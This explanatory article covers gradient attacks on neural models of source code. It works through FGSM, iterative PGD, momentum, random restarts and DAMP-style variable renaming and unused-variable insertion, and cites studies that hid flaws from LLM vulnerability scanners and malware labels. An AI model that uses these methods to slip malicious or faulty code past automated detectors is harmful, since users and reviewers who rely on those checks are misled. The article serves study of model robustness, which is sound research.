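# Single-step and iterative gradient attacks on neural models of source code

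## What is a gradient attack on a model of source code?

A model of code is a neural network that takes a program as input and predicts something about it, such as what it does or whether it has a defect. In a gradient attack, the attacker edits the program to make the model's prediction wrong, without changing what the program does when it runs. The attacker chooses the edit by calculating how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. The idea comes from image recognition, where researchers found in 2013 that tiny, calculated changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. Programs are harder to attack this way because a variable name can't be changed by a tiny amount, and a careless edit can stop the program from compiling.

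Four tasks recur in this research. Functionality classification sorts programs by the problem they solve. An error may only misfile a program, but Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, point out that the same technique used against a malware detector would let malicious code reach users with a "benign" label. Clone detection decides whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and a miss leaves copied code and any flaws in it unnoticed. Defect prediction flags faulty code, and a miss is most serious where no person checks afterwards. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, studied scanners of the kind that decide without human review whether code may be merged, and could hide at least 87% of the flaws that five of their six models had caught. Method naming proposes a name for a piece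 of code from its contents, and a bad name misleads programmers who rely on it instead of reading the code.

### From program text to a prediction

For example, a short Java method sorts an array of integers by comparing neighbouring elements, swapping them if they are in the wrong order, and repeating until a pass makes no swaps. The method has the placeholder name `f1`, so its purpose isn't clear from its heading. One of its lines is `int temp = array[j];`.

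The first step is to split the text into tokens, the smallest units of the language. This line has eight: `int`, `temp`, `=`, `array`, `[`, `j`, `]` and `;`. Three of them (`temp`, `array` and `j`) are identifiers, names that the programmer was free to choose. A network only calculates with numbers, so the model has a vocabulary of known tokens and a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Training sets these numbers, and names that programmers use in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings.

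Next, some models process the tokens in order, while others work on a graph of the program. The model in this example is code2vec, which Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018) trained on 14 million methods to predict a method's name from its body. It starts from the syntax tree, the branching structure that a parser builds from the code, with identifiers and constants at the leaves. The model takes pairs of leaves and the path through the tree that joins each pair. For the statement `x = 7`, the leaves are `x` and `7`, and the path goes up from `x` to the assignment and down to `7`.

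Each leaf has an embedding and so does each path. The model joins the three embeddings end to end and condenses them, using learned weights, into one vector $\tilde{c}_i$. It then takes a weighted average of all these vectors:

$$v = \sum_i \alpha_i \tilde{c}_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(\tilde{c}_i \cdot a)}{\sum_j \exp(\tilde{c}_j \cdot a)}$$

Here $a$ is another learned vector, which determines how much each pair of leaves counts, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. The result $v$ represents the whole method. The model scores each name it could predict by comparing $v$ with a learned vector for that name, then converts the scores into probabilities. For the sorting method, the model gives `sort` the highest probability, 98.54%.

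### Loss and the input gradient

The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For code2vec it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, $J = -\log q(y)$. At a probability of 98.54% the loss is about 0.015. At 50% it would be 0.69, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Training lowers the loss $J$ by adjusting the network's weights, the learned numbers written together as $\theta$. The training algorithm computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It does not change the programs in the training set.

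In an attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, called the input gradient. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the corresponding number in the input rose slightly. For example, if the entry for the third number in the embedding of `array` is 2, raising that number by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in a network, can compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the input, so an attacker who has the weights needs almost no additional tools.

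The gradient is only reliable near the point where the attacker computed it, so it matters whether an attack takes one large step or recomputes the gradient along the way. Attacks on code have a second difficulty, because a shifted embedding generally matches no real name. The attacker still has to use the gradient to choose a name that a programmer could type.

### The attacker's aim

Let $M$ be the model and $P$ a program that it labels correctly, so that $M(P) = y$. The attacker wants a program $P'$ that meets three conditions:

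- $P'$ obeys the rules of the language and compiles;
- $P'$ gives the same output as $P$ on every legal input;
- $M(P') \neq y$.

*Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this definition, and *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense Methods for Deep Learning Models* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) still uses it. The attack is non-targeted because any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack replaces the last condition with $M(P') = y_{bad}$, where the attacker picks the wrong label $y_{bad}$ in advance. A non-targeted attack increases the loss for the correct label, while a targeted attack decreases the loss computed as if $y_{bad}$ were correct. The two aims are equivalent for a defect detector with only two possible answers. For a model like code2vec, which has a huge list of possible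 names, producing one particular wrong name is a much stricter requirement than producing any wrong name.

Yefet and his co-authors tried the stricter task on the sorting method. They arbitrarily chose `contains` as the target, and their gradient calculation led them to rename `array` to `ttypes`. For a second target, `escape`, they left the existing code unchanged and added a declaration of an unused variable.

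| Edit to the sorting method | Predicted name | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | `sort` | 98.54% |
| Rename `array` to `ttypes` | `contains` | 99.97% |
| Add the unused variable `upperhexdigits` | `escape` | 100% |

All three versions sort an array in the same way. After the renaming, `sort` and every other name share the remaining 0.03%, so the loss for the correct label rises from 0.015 to at least about 8. The model's confidence also increased when its answer became wrong, so a user who discards low-confidence predictions would have kept this one. Large language models show a similar pattern. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) links disruption around misleadingly renamed identifiers to more high-confidence errors.

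The structure of code2vec partly explains the result. The name `array` occurs nine times in the method, and renaming it changes the embedding at one or both ends of every path that touches those nine leaves, although the paths themselves stay the same. The unused variable instead adds new pairs of leaves to the average, and since the weights must add up to 1, new pairs with high scores reduce the weight of the old ones. Rare names probably make these attacks easier. Yefet and colleagues note that frequent names have more stable embeddings because they appear more often in training, and `ttypes` is an uncommon name for an array.

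### Why attackers rename variables and add unused ones

There are many other ways to rewrite a program without changing its behaviour. Pan and colleagues list sixteen kinds of edit, including turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop and writing `b < a` for `a > b`. They say renaming is the most common form of attack.

Renaming suits a gradient attack because a name has an embedding, and the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Swapping two statements provides no such gradient, so Yefet and colleagues exclude it from their targeted attacks. Inserting an unused declaration also relies on renaming. The attacker gives the new variable a random name, then uses the gradient to search for a better one.

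Renaming is also practical because one decision changes the code in many places, the result still compiles, and a reader may not care what a minor variable is called. Adding an unused declaration leaves every original line intact. The obvious defence against this is to remove unused variables before the model gets the code. Yefet and colleagues answer that no algorithm can detect unreachable code in every case. That is true, but ordinary code checkers routinely flag unused local variables, so the argument is stronger for disguised dead code than for the bare declaration in their example.

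Nobody can run a program on every possible input to check that an edit preserves its behavior, so researchers use types of edits designed to preserve it. Renaming does so only within limits, because changing the name of a public method breaks any outside code that calls it, and some languages let a program look up its own names while running. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) therefore restricts the edits to local variables. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) excludes names that could affect such lookups or interactions with outside code, then checks that the syntax tree is identical apart from the new names. The attacker must also replace every occurrence of the old name and avoid any name already in use.

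These attacks depend on models using names to make predictions. Programmers usually choose names that describe what the code does, so names help prediction on ordinary code but can mislead a model when they don't match the code's behaviour. Shen and colleagues replaced names first with blanks like `var0` and then with names from unrelated code. Performance generally fell, and the models' answers often shifted towards what the borrowed names suggested. The effect was smaller on a type-inference task where nearby code determined the answer. Most of the models in that study date from 2023 and 2024, but *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study on Claude Opus 4.6, also found that wrong but plausible names remained in code the model had reconstructed. Both studies show that much larger models still have the weakness that gradient attacks exploit, though neither tested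 such attacks.

Recent attacks that don't use gradients make the same two edits. The attack in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) changes both identifiers and structure. To change the structure, it has a language model insert one to four lines with no effect into each block of code.

### Who can compute the gradient?

An attacker with white-box access can see the model's outputs and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit a program and get back a label, sometimes with probabilities, and cannot compute an input gradient directly.

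The gradient mainly saves the attacker computation. Suppose the attacker has a vocabulary of 5,000 candidate names, the size that Zhang and colleagues used for one of their models. Renaming one chosen variable in the sorting method leaves about 5,000 options, and an attacker could run the model on each of them without a gradient. The gradient replaces most of those runs with a single calculation that points to promising names. The saving grows quickly once the attacker may change several names together. The sorting method has five names that the attacker could change, and there are about $3 \times 10^{18}$ ways to rename all five, far too many to try.

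The `ttypes` example shows that gradients can work on discrete names, at least against a model like code2vec. Early on, opinions differed about whether attackers could use gradients. Zhang and colleagues thought them hard to exploit because programs are discrete, and built a black-box attack instead. It proposes a random new name and always accepts it if the probability of the correct label falls. Otherwise, it accepts the name with a probability that depends on how much worse the change is for the attacker.

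The more lasting objection is that attackers may not have access to a model's gradients. Companies often run their models on remote servers and give users only the answers, so Pan and colleagues regard white-box attacks as limited in practice. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (2025) calls gradient-based optimisation infeasible against modern large language models because they do not expose their gradients. That is true of closed models but not of all language models, since some developers publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then compute the gradients. An attacker who cannot access one model's gradients may also compute them on a similar model and hope that the edited program fools both, as *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) does against models that search for code.

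## How does one large gradient step differ from many small ones?

Researchers developed the standard gradient attacks for images, where an attacker can shift each pixel value by any small amount. The same mathematics applies to the numbers in an embedding, but the attacker must then find a real name that matches the changed embedding.

To keep the change small, the attacker changes each number in the input by at most a chosen limit $\epsilon$. The permitted inputs form a box centred on the original, and the attacker looks for the point in it with the highest loss. A single-step attack computes the input gradient once, at the centre, and jumps to the edge of the box. An iterative attack takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats.

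### One step: FGSM

Write $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$ for the input gradient and $\delta$ for the change to the input. Close to $x$, the loss is almost a straight slope:

$$J(x + \delta) \approx J(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Each $\delta_i$ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them one at a time. If $g_i$ is positive, the best permitted choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is negative, it is $-\epsilon$. If $g_i$ is zero, the approximation gives no reason to move, and $\text{sign}(0) = 0$ leaves that number alone. Together these choices give

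$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g)$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this attack as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A targeted version uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.

According to the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the input has $n$ numbers and their slopes average $m$ in absolute value, the rise is $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the input even though no number moves by more than $\epsilon$. With 10,000 numbers, an average slope of 0.05 and a limit of 0.01, each number adds only 0.0005 to the loss, but the total rise is 5, enough to take the correct label from near certainty to a probability below 1%.

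For logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, FGSM finds the worst point in the box exactly. Goodfellow and his co-authors used it on a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the worst point, and the approximation gets less reliable as $\epsilon$ grows.

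### Many steps: I-FGSM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated FGSM with a smaller step $\alpha$:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left\{ x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)) \right\}$$

Clipping works on each number separately. If a step takes a number more than $\epsilon$ away from its original value, clipping puts it back on the edge of the box. For images, it also keeps pixels within their valid range. Kurakin and his co-authors called this attack the basic iterative method (BIM), and others call it iterative FGSM or I-FGSM. They changed each pixel by 1 per step on a scale of 0 to 255 and chose enough steps for the attack to reach the edge. For $\epsilon = 16$, their rule gives 20 steps.

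Projected gradient descent (PGD) became the standard version after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at a conference in 2018. Its update is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)) \right)$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes and the projection $\Pi$ returns a point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. When that set is a box, projection is the same thing as clipping, so one PGD step is identical to one I-FGSM step. The practical difference is the starting point. PGD usually begins at a random point in the box, and the attacker may run it several times and keep the most damaging result. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still defines PGD this way, as BIM with a random start.

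Two results labelled "PGD" may come from different algorithms. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) uses the gradient itself in PGD instead of its sign, and some researchers use the name for runs that start at the original input.

### Why curvature matters

If the loss is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere in the box. Every step of I-FGSM then goes in the same direction, and the attack ends at the same corner as FGSM, provided the steps add up to at least $\epsilon$. The same is true for a nonlinear loss if no slope changes sign along the way, because both attacks use only the signs of the slopes.

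A small example shows what happens when one does. Suppose an input has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is

$$L(a, b) = a + 0.5b - b^2$$

The attack starts at (0, 0) with $\epsilon = 1$, and the model's label flips when the loss exceeds 1. The gradient is $(1,\ 0.5 - 2b)$, or (1, 0.5) at the start. Both components are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.5 there, but the true loss is $1 + 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$, so the attack fails.

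I-FGSM with four steps of 0.25 starts in the same direction:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.3125 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.5625 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.8125 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.25) | 1.0625 |

After the first step the slope for $b$ is zero, so the attack leaves $b$ unchanged and keeps raising $a$. It succeeds with a loss of 1.0625, the highest value in the box.

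A shorter single step would not have solved FGSM's problem. A step of length $s$ in its direction gives a loss of $1.5s - s^2$, which peaks at 0.5625 when $s = 0.75$ and then falls. The attack needs to change $a$ and $b$ by different amounts, but the gradient at the start does not show this. Without the curved term, the loss is $a + 0.5b$, and both attacks end at (1, 1) with a loss of 1.5. In that case, the three extra gradients I-FGSM computes do not increase the loss it reaches.

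The step size of 0.25 is also convenient because it brings $b$ exactly to its best value. With ten steps of 0.1, $b$ ends up alternating between 0.2 and 0.3, and the attack still succeeds with a final loss of 1.06. With two steps of 0.5, $b$ overshoots to 0.5 and then returns to 0, so the loss is exactly 1 and the attack just fails.

### How curved are real networks?

Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. They included LSTMs, which process a sequence one item at a time, among the networks designed to behave in "very linear ways". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this with direct measurements. Many networks are made of linear pieces, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more boundaries between pieces than a random direction did. This rules out a single linear region around the input.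 The measurements don't show how often the slopes change sign, which determines whether one large step and many small ones give different results.

The gap between one step and many also depends on the size of the limit $\epsilon$. Mądry and colleagues found that for small $\epsilon$ the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where PGD does. At larger limits the gap can be wide. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked four image classifiers with $\epsilon = 16$ on the 0 to 255 scale, using 1,000 pictures that the models had labelled correctly. FGSM fooled the models on 55.3% to 72.9% of the pictures, while ten steps of I-FGSM fooled them on 98.6% to 100%. Raising the limit far enough made FGSM less successful against one of the models, Inception v3, just as a longer single step eventually lowers the loss in the example above.

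Kurakin and colleagues tested limits up to 128 on the same type of model. FGSM halved its accuracy even at the smallest limits, had little further effect until $\epsilon = 32$, and then slowly drove accuracy towards zero. By that point the changes had ruined the pictures for people too, so FGSM's success at large limits is weak evidence that its direction was good. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM did below $\epsilon = 48$ and then stopped improving.

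Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The normally trained network mostly failed after the first step, so the other 19 added little. Durgule also trained two networks on attacked pictures, with changes limited to 0.1 for one and 0.2 for the other, and used cosine similarity to measure how far the gradient turned between steps. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Early in the attack, it averaged 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second.

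A one-step attack should do badly where the gradient changes direction that quickly, but recomputing the gradient at each step doesn't guarantee success either. The network with the less stable gradients was much harder to fool, keeping 68.24% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 0.2, compared with 8.35% for the other network. These results come from one small architecture and one dataset.

### What each step costs

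Computing an input gradient takes one forward pass to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. FGSM does this once. An attack with $T$ steps does it $T$ times, or $RT$ times with $R$ restarts. Each run needs one more forward pass to check whether the final input fools the model. An iterative attack can check its intermediate inputs without extra passes, because the forward pass for the next step also gives the model's label for the current input. It can stop as soon as that label is wrong. The steps within a run have to happen one after another, but restarts can run in parallel.

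The results of Mądry and his co-authors show what the extra computation can buy. They attacked a network for handwritten digits that they had trained to resist PGD, with $\epsilon = 0.3$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 1:

| Attack | Gradients per picture | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 800 | 90.4% |
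| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The first gradient lowers accuracy by 3.2 points, and the other 1,999 lower it by another 6.3. On a network for small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 56.1% with FGSM, 50.0% with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with 20, so the first gradient accounted for 31.2 of the 41.5 points lost. Both networks had been trained against PGD, though, which makes them unusually hard to attack with any number of steps.

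Comparisons between attacks can easily hide how much computation each one uses. *AttackBench* (2024) found that researchers proposing new attacks had tested them with different settings and different numbers of forward and backward passes, which can unfairly favour one method. It therefore gives every attack the same maximum number of passes. By that standard, a fair comparison for 40-step PGD would be an attack that is also allowed 40 gradients, whereas single-step FGSM uses only one.

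### When more steps do not help

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes PGD as "obviously" more powerful than FGSM, which is usually true when the attacker has chosen the settings well. But *SDM* (2026) notes that BIM and PGD can still settle on local optima and are highly sensitive to their settings.

The simplest failure is an attack that never gets far enough. In the two-number example, four steps of 0.1 end at (0.4, 0.2) with a loss of 0.46, which is lower than FGSM's 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran into the same problem with a small network that detects intrusions in network traffic. They averaged its accuracy over limits from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. FGSM scored 0.713, and PGD always had ten steps:

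| PGD step size | Furthest the ten steps can go | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

PGD beats FGSM only when its ten steps are large enough to reach the edge of the largest box. Ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, but Rajhans and Khawarev treat them as adding up to 0.30. Clipping puts a point that overshoots on the edge, although they blame it for keeping PGD away from there. Setting the step size to $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, as they advise, does fix the shortfall. The scores come from single runs, so the small differences between them are less reliable than the overall pattern.

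A step can also be too large. In *Robust DDoS-Attack Classification With 3D CNNs Against Adversarial Methods*, Bragg, Dorsey and colleagues (2025) measured 55% accuracy under both FGSM and PGD on a classifier that detects floods of malicious traffic. They list PGD settings of 40 steps of size 1.1 within a limit of 1.225. Each step is almost as large as the limit, so PGD could hardly make finer adjustments than FGSM. Accuracy also had little room to fall further, because the classifier labelled nearly everything as malicious under both attacks, and half of the traffic in the dataset was malicious.

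A zero gradient stops both FGSM and I-FGSM. Because they use only the gradient's sign, a slope of 0.001 moves a number as far as a slope of 10, but a slope of exactly zero doesn't move it at all. If the loss is $b^2$ and the attack starts at $b = 0$, both methods stay there, even though any move would raise the loss. Zero slopes can occur in practice because some network units have a constant output over part of their range, and because a computer may round a tiny slope to zero when the model is extremely confident. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) describes a related problem for an idealised attack that takes infinitely small steps. The attack stops wherever the gradient is zero, which may be a true peak or a saddle point, where the loss still rises in some directions.

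An iterative attack can also get stuck on a low peak that a single step would jump over. Suppose the loss along one coordinate rises until 0.35, falls until 0.55, and then rises to its highest value at 1, the edge of the box. Starting from 0 with steps of 0.1, I-FGSM reaches 0.4, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, while FGSM reaches 1 in its single step.

### What momentum and random starts change

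Dong and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of trap with momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Their method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $v$ that starts at zero:

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(v_{t+1})$$

Each gradient is divided by the sum of the absolute values of its components, so a gradient from a steep point doesn't dominate the running total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of that total carries over to the next step. At $\mu = 0$ the method is plain I-FGSM, and at $\mu = 1$ it adds up all the normalized gradients so far with equal weight.

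With $\mu = 1$, momentum solves the two-peak example. Four uphill steps bring the attack to 0.4 with a running total of 4. Two downhill gradients reduce the total to 2, which is still positive, so the attack crosses the dip and reaches 1 on its tenth step. A longer dip or a shorter climb could still have trapped it. In the earlier two-number example, momentum carries $b$ past its best value of 0.25 to 0.5 and brings it back on the fourth step, so the attack ends at the same point as I-FGSM.

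Momentum made almost no difference to how often Dong and his co-authors fooled the model whose gradients they were using, since I-FGSM already succeeded nearly every time. Any poor local maxima I-FGSM reached were good enough to fool that model. Momentum helped when they tried the same pictures on other models, and new attacks of that kind still build on momentum methods, as in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025). Successive steps also pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it, but this consistency takes time to build up. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) reports almost no similarity between the gradients before the momentum has settled.

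Starting from a random point is another way to avoid the trap. In the two-peak example, a start drawn uniformly from the box between −1 and 1 has a 22.5% chance of falling beyond the dip, and from there ordinary small steps lead to the higher peak. Ten independent starts give about a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. A random start also moves the attack off an isolated flat point, such as $b = 0$ when the loss is $b^2$.

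The drawback is that a random start may be on the wrong side of the box, and the attack then needs enough steps to cover up to $2\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$. The 40-step attack on handwritten digits used a step size of 0.01, so a run could move at most 0.4 across a box 0.6 wide. That may partly explain why 100 steps did more damage.

Mądry and his co-authors also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at many different local maxima, but the losses there were very similar, with no extreme outliers. Poor local maxima therefore seem to be less of a problem in these networks than in the two-peak example. Restarts can still matter when a slightly higher loss is enough to flip the prediction. On the handwritten digits, 20 restarts of the 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% but took 20 times as much computation.

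## What is a gradient step when the input is a program?

The two numbers $a$ and $b$ in the earlier example can also be the embedding of a variable. Suppose a program has a variable `i` with the embedding (0, 0). The model's loss is still $L(a, b) = a + 0.5b - b^2$, and its label still flips when the loss exceeds 1. The attacker may rename `i` to any of three other names in the vocabulary:

| Name | Embedding | Loss predicted from the gradient at `i` | True loss |
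|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| `len` | (1, 0.25) | 1.125 | 1.0625 |
| `buf` | (0.5, 1.2) | 1.1 | −0.34 |

The gradient at `i` is (1, 0.5), so the prediction for `len` is $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 1.125$. Only `len` really fools the model, and the attacker would like to find it without trying every name. (A real loss of the kind described earlier can't be negative, but that doesn't matter here.)

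### Why a shifted embedding is not a program

An FGSM step of 0.25 moves the embedding of `i` to (0.25, 0.25), which matches none of the names. Repeated names cause a second problem, because a renaming has to move every copy of a name together. An attack that treats the nine occurrences of `array` in the sorting method as separate inputs gets nine different gradients and pushes the copies to nine different points. Even if each point happened to match a name, the resulting program would refer to undeclared variables.

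Some attacks address neither problem and stop in embedding space. The shifted embeddings they produce are useful to someone who runs the model and wants to study it or train it on harder inputs. An outsider who can only submit source code can't use them and needs a program-space attack, which produces a program that compiles.

An attack can succeed in embedding space but fail as a renaming, and the reverse is also possible. With a limit of 1, the four-step attack in the earlier example reached (1, 0.25) and fooled the model. But if the program already calls a function named `len`, the attacker may have to avoid that name, and neither of the two remaining names fools the model. With a limit of 0.5, the highest loss in the box is 0.5625, so every embedding-space attack fails. Renaming `i` to `len` still works if that name is available, because a renaming doesn't have to stay inside the box.

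The limit $\epsilon$ has no obvious equivalent for names. Yefet and colleagues point out that every change to code is perceptible, so they allow only one edit but don't limit its size. The new name can be any in the vocabulary, however far it is from the old one.

### Taking the nearest name

One way back to a program is to take the step in embedding space and then choose the name closest to the new point. In the example, the result depends entirely on the length of the FGSM step:

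| Change to each number | Nearest name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.425 | `i` | No change |
| Between 0.425 and 0.625 | `len` | Fools the model |
| More than 0.625 | `count` | Fails |

Many small steps make this worse if the attacker rounds to a name after each one. A step of 0.25 rounds back to `i` every time, so the attack never leaves its starting point. Rounding only at the end works better here because the four steps finish exactly on `len`. In a real vocabulary, the end point would rarely match a name exactly, and the nearest name could have a very different loss.

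Yefet and colleagues considered this method but chose another, because the nearest name is not guaranteed to help the attack. The gradient determines where the embedding moves, but the method then picks a name by distance alone.

### Scoring every name with one gradient

The Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP) attack differentiates the loss with respect to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the current name's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else.

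Models normally store a name as an index, such as 412. An index is no use to a gradient attack, because name 413 has no particular relation to name 412 and there is nothing between them. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of embeddings gives the same embedding as looking up the index, but it also gives the attacker a slope for every name. Write $\bar{v}$ for the one-hot vector of the current name and $c$ for the program. A non-targeted DAMP step is

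$$v' = \bar{v} + \eta \cdot \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A targeted step uses $y_{bad}$ and subtracts:

$$v' = \bar{v} - \eta \cdot \nabla_{\bar{v}} J(\theta, c, y_{bad})$$

The attack then renames the variable to the name with the largest entry in $v'$. Taking this argmax guarantees that the new name is in the vocabulary.

The chain rule shows what the entries mean. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the variable's embedding and $e(t)$ the embedding of name $t$. The entry of $\nabla_{\bar{v}} J$ for $t$ is $e(t) \cdot g$. If the current name is $s$, changing it to $t$ should therefore raise the loss by about

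$$(e(t) - e(s)) \cdot g$$

This is the predicted loss in the first table, since `i` starts with a loss of zero. Multiplying the embedding table by $g$ once gives the score for every name.

The step size $\eta$ matters very little. It scales the scores of all the new names equally, so it can't change their order. It only determines whether the best new name overtakes the current one, which starts with an extra 1 from $\bar{v}$. In the example, `count` overtakes `i` when $\eta$ exceeds 2/3. An attacker who excludes the current name doesn't need to choose $\eta$. The entries of $v'$ are scores that can be negative and needn't add up to 1, although Yefet and colleagues call $v'$ a distribution over names.

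In the example, DAMP first chooses `count`, which has a score of 1.5, but the true loss at `count` is 0.5 and the attack fails. The argmax picks the best name under a straight-line approximation of the loss, and `count` is far enough from `i` that the curved term cancels most of the predicted gain.

Some models build the embedding of a name from its characters. Yefet and colleagues attacked two such models by computing the gradient with respect to the characters, so the attack could produce names outside any fixed vocabulary. In one C# program, renaming the local variable `destination` to `scsqbhj` made the model choose the wrong field to fill a gap in a different method. Both fields had the same type, so the code would still compile with the wrong one.

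### Names with several parts and several occurrences

Larger models usually split an identifier into pieces and have an embedding for each piece. *Vulnerable Code Search* scores replacements for one piece at a time. The aim is to make irrelevant code match a search query, so the attack raises a similarity score $G$ instead of a classifier's loss. If the piece $t$ appears in a given identifier at the positions $\mathcal{P}$, the score for replacing it with $t'$ is

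$$(e(t') - e(t)) \cdot \sum_{i \in \mathcal{P}} g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of $G$ at position $i$. The sum handles the problem of repeated names. A replacement that raises the similarity by 0.8 at one occurrence and lowers it by 0.5 at another gets a total score of 0.3. In DAMP, one shared one-hot vector for the variable has the same effect.

The attack chooses the best replacement for each piece separately. The positions don't overlap, so the gains add up under the linear approximation. In the real model, changing one name can change the effect of changing another, so it makes sense to recompute the gradient. The attack runs for five rounds and keeps the best version, or the original if no change helps.

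The highest-scoring piece may not produce a usable name, so the attack considers only pieces that can appear in an identifier. It also preserves naming style by requiring at least as many underscores or capital letters as before. Across 10,000 pairs of queries and Python snippets, these style rules lowered the average gain in similarity only slightly, from 39.48 points to 38.86, on a scale where identical directions score 100. There were usually other names almost as good as the best one.

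In the same experiments, the full attack combines the gradient with a reward for pieces that resemble words in the query. Without the gradient, that reward still produced a gain of 30.91 points. But search models already favour code that shares words with the query, so an attacker has a good guess before computing anything. An attacker has no equally obvious list of words to try against a defect detector.

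### Depth and width

DAMP can recover from a bad first choice by computing another gradient at the new name. The gradient at `count` is (1, −1.5). Moving from there to `len` changes the embedding by (0, −0.75), which gives a score of 1.125. The scores for `i` and `buf` are 0.5 and −0.8, so the second step picks `len`, which fools the model.

Depth is the maximum number of these successive gradient steps. Unlike the small steps of I-FGSM or PGD, each one replaces the variable's current name with a complete new name. Even after ten steps, the program differs from the original in only one variable's name, so the attack needs no clipping to keep the changes within a limit.

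More depth doesn't guarantee success. If the vocabulary didn't contain `len`, the second gradient would take the attack from `count` back to `i`. The third would lead to `count` again, and the attack would alternate between the two names until it ran out of steps.

Width is the number of top-scoring names the attack tries at each step. With a width of two, the attacker runs the model on both `count` and `len` after the first gradient and finds the name that succeeds. This is still a single-step attack because it computes only one gradient. In the example, it needs the same three forward passes as the two-step search (one each for `i`, `count` and `len`) but one backward pass instead of two.

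Combining depth and width gives a breadth-first search, which tests all the names at one level before moving to the next. With width $w$ and depth $d$, it tests up to $w + w^2 + \dots + w^d$ names and computes up to $1 + w + \dots + w^{d-1}$ gradients. Yefet and colleagues used a width and depth of two for code2vec, so the search could test at most six names using three gradients. For the graph network GGNN, they used a width of one and a depth of three. Another graph network, GNN-FiLM, needed a depth of ten. They report that every search took at most a few seconds.

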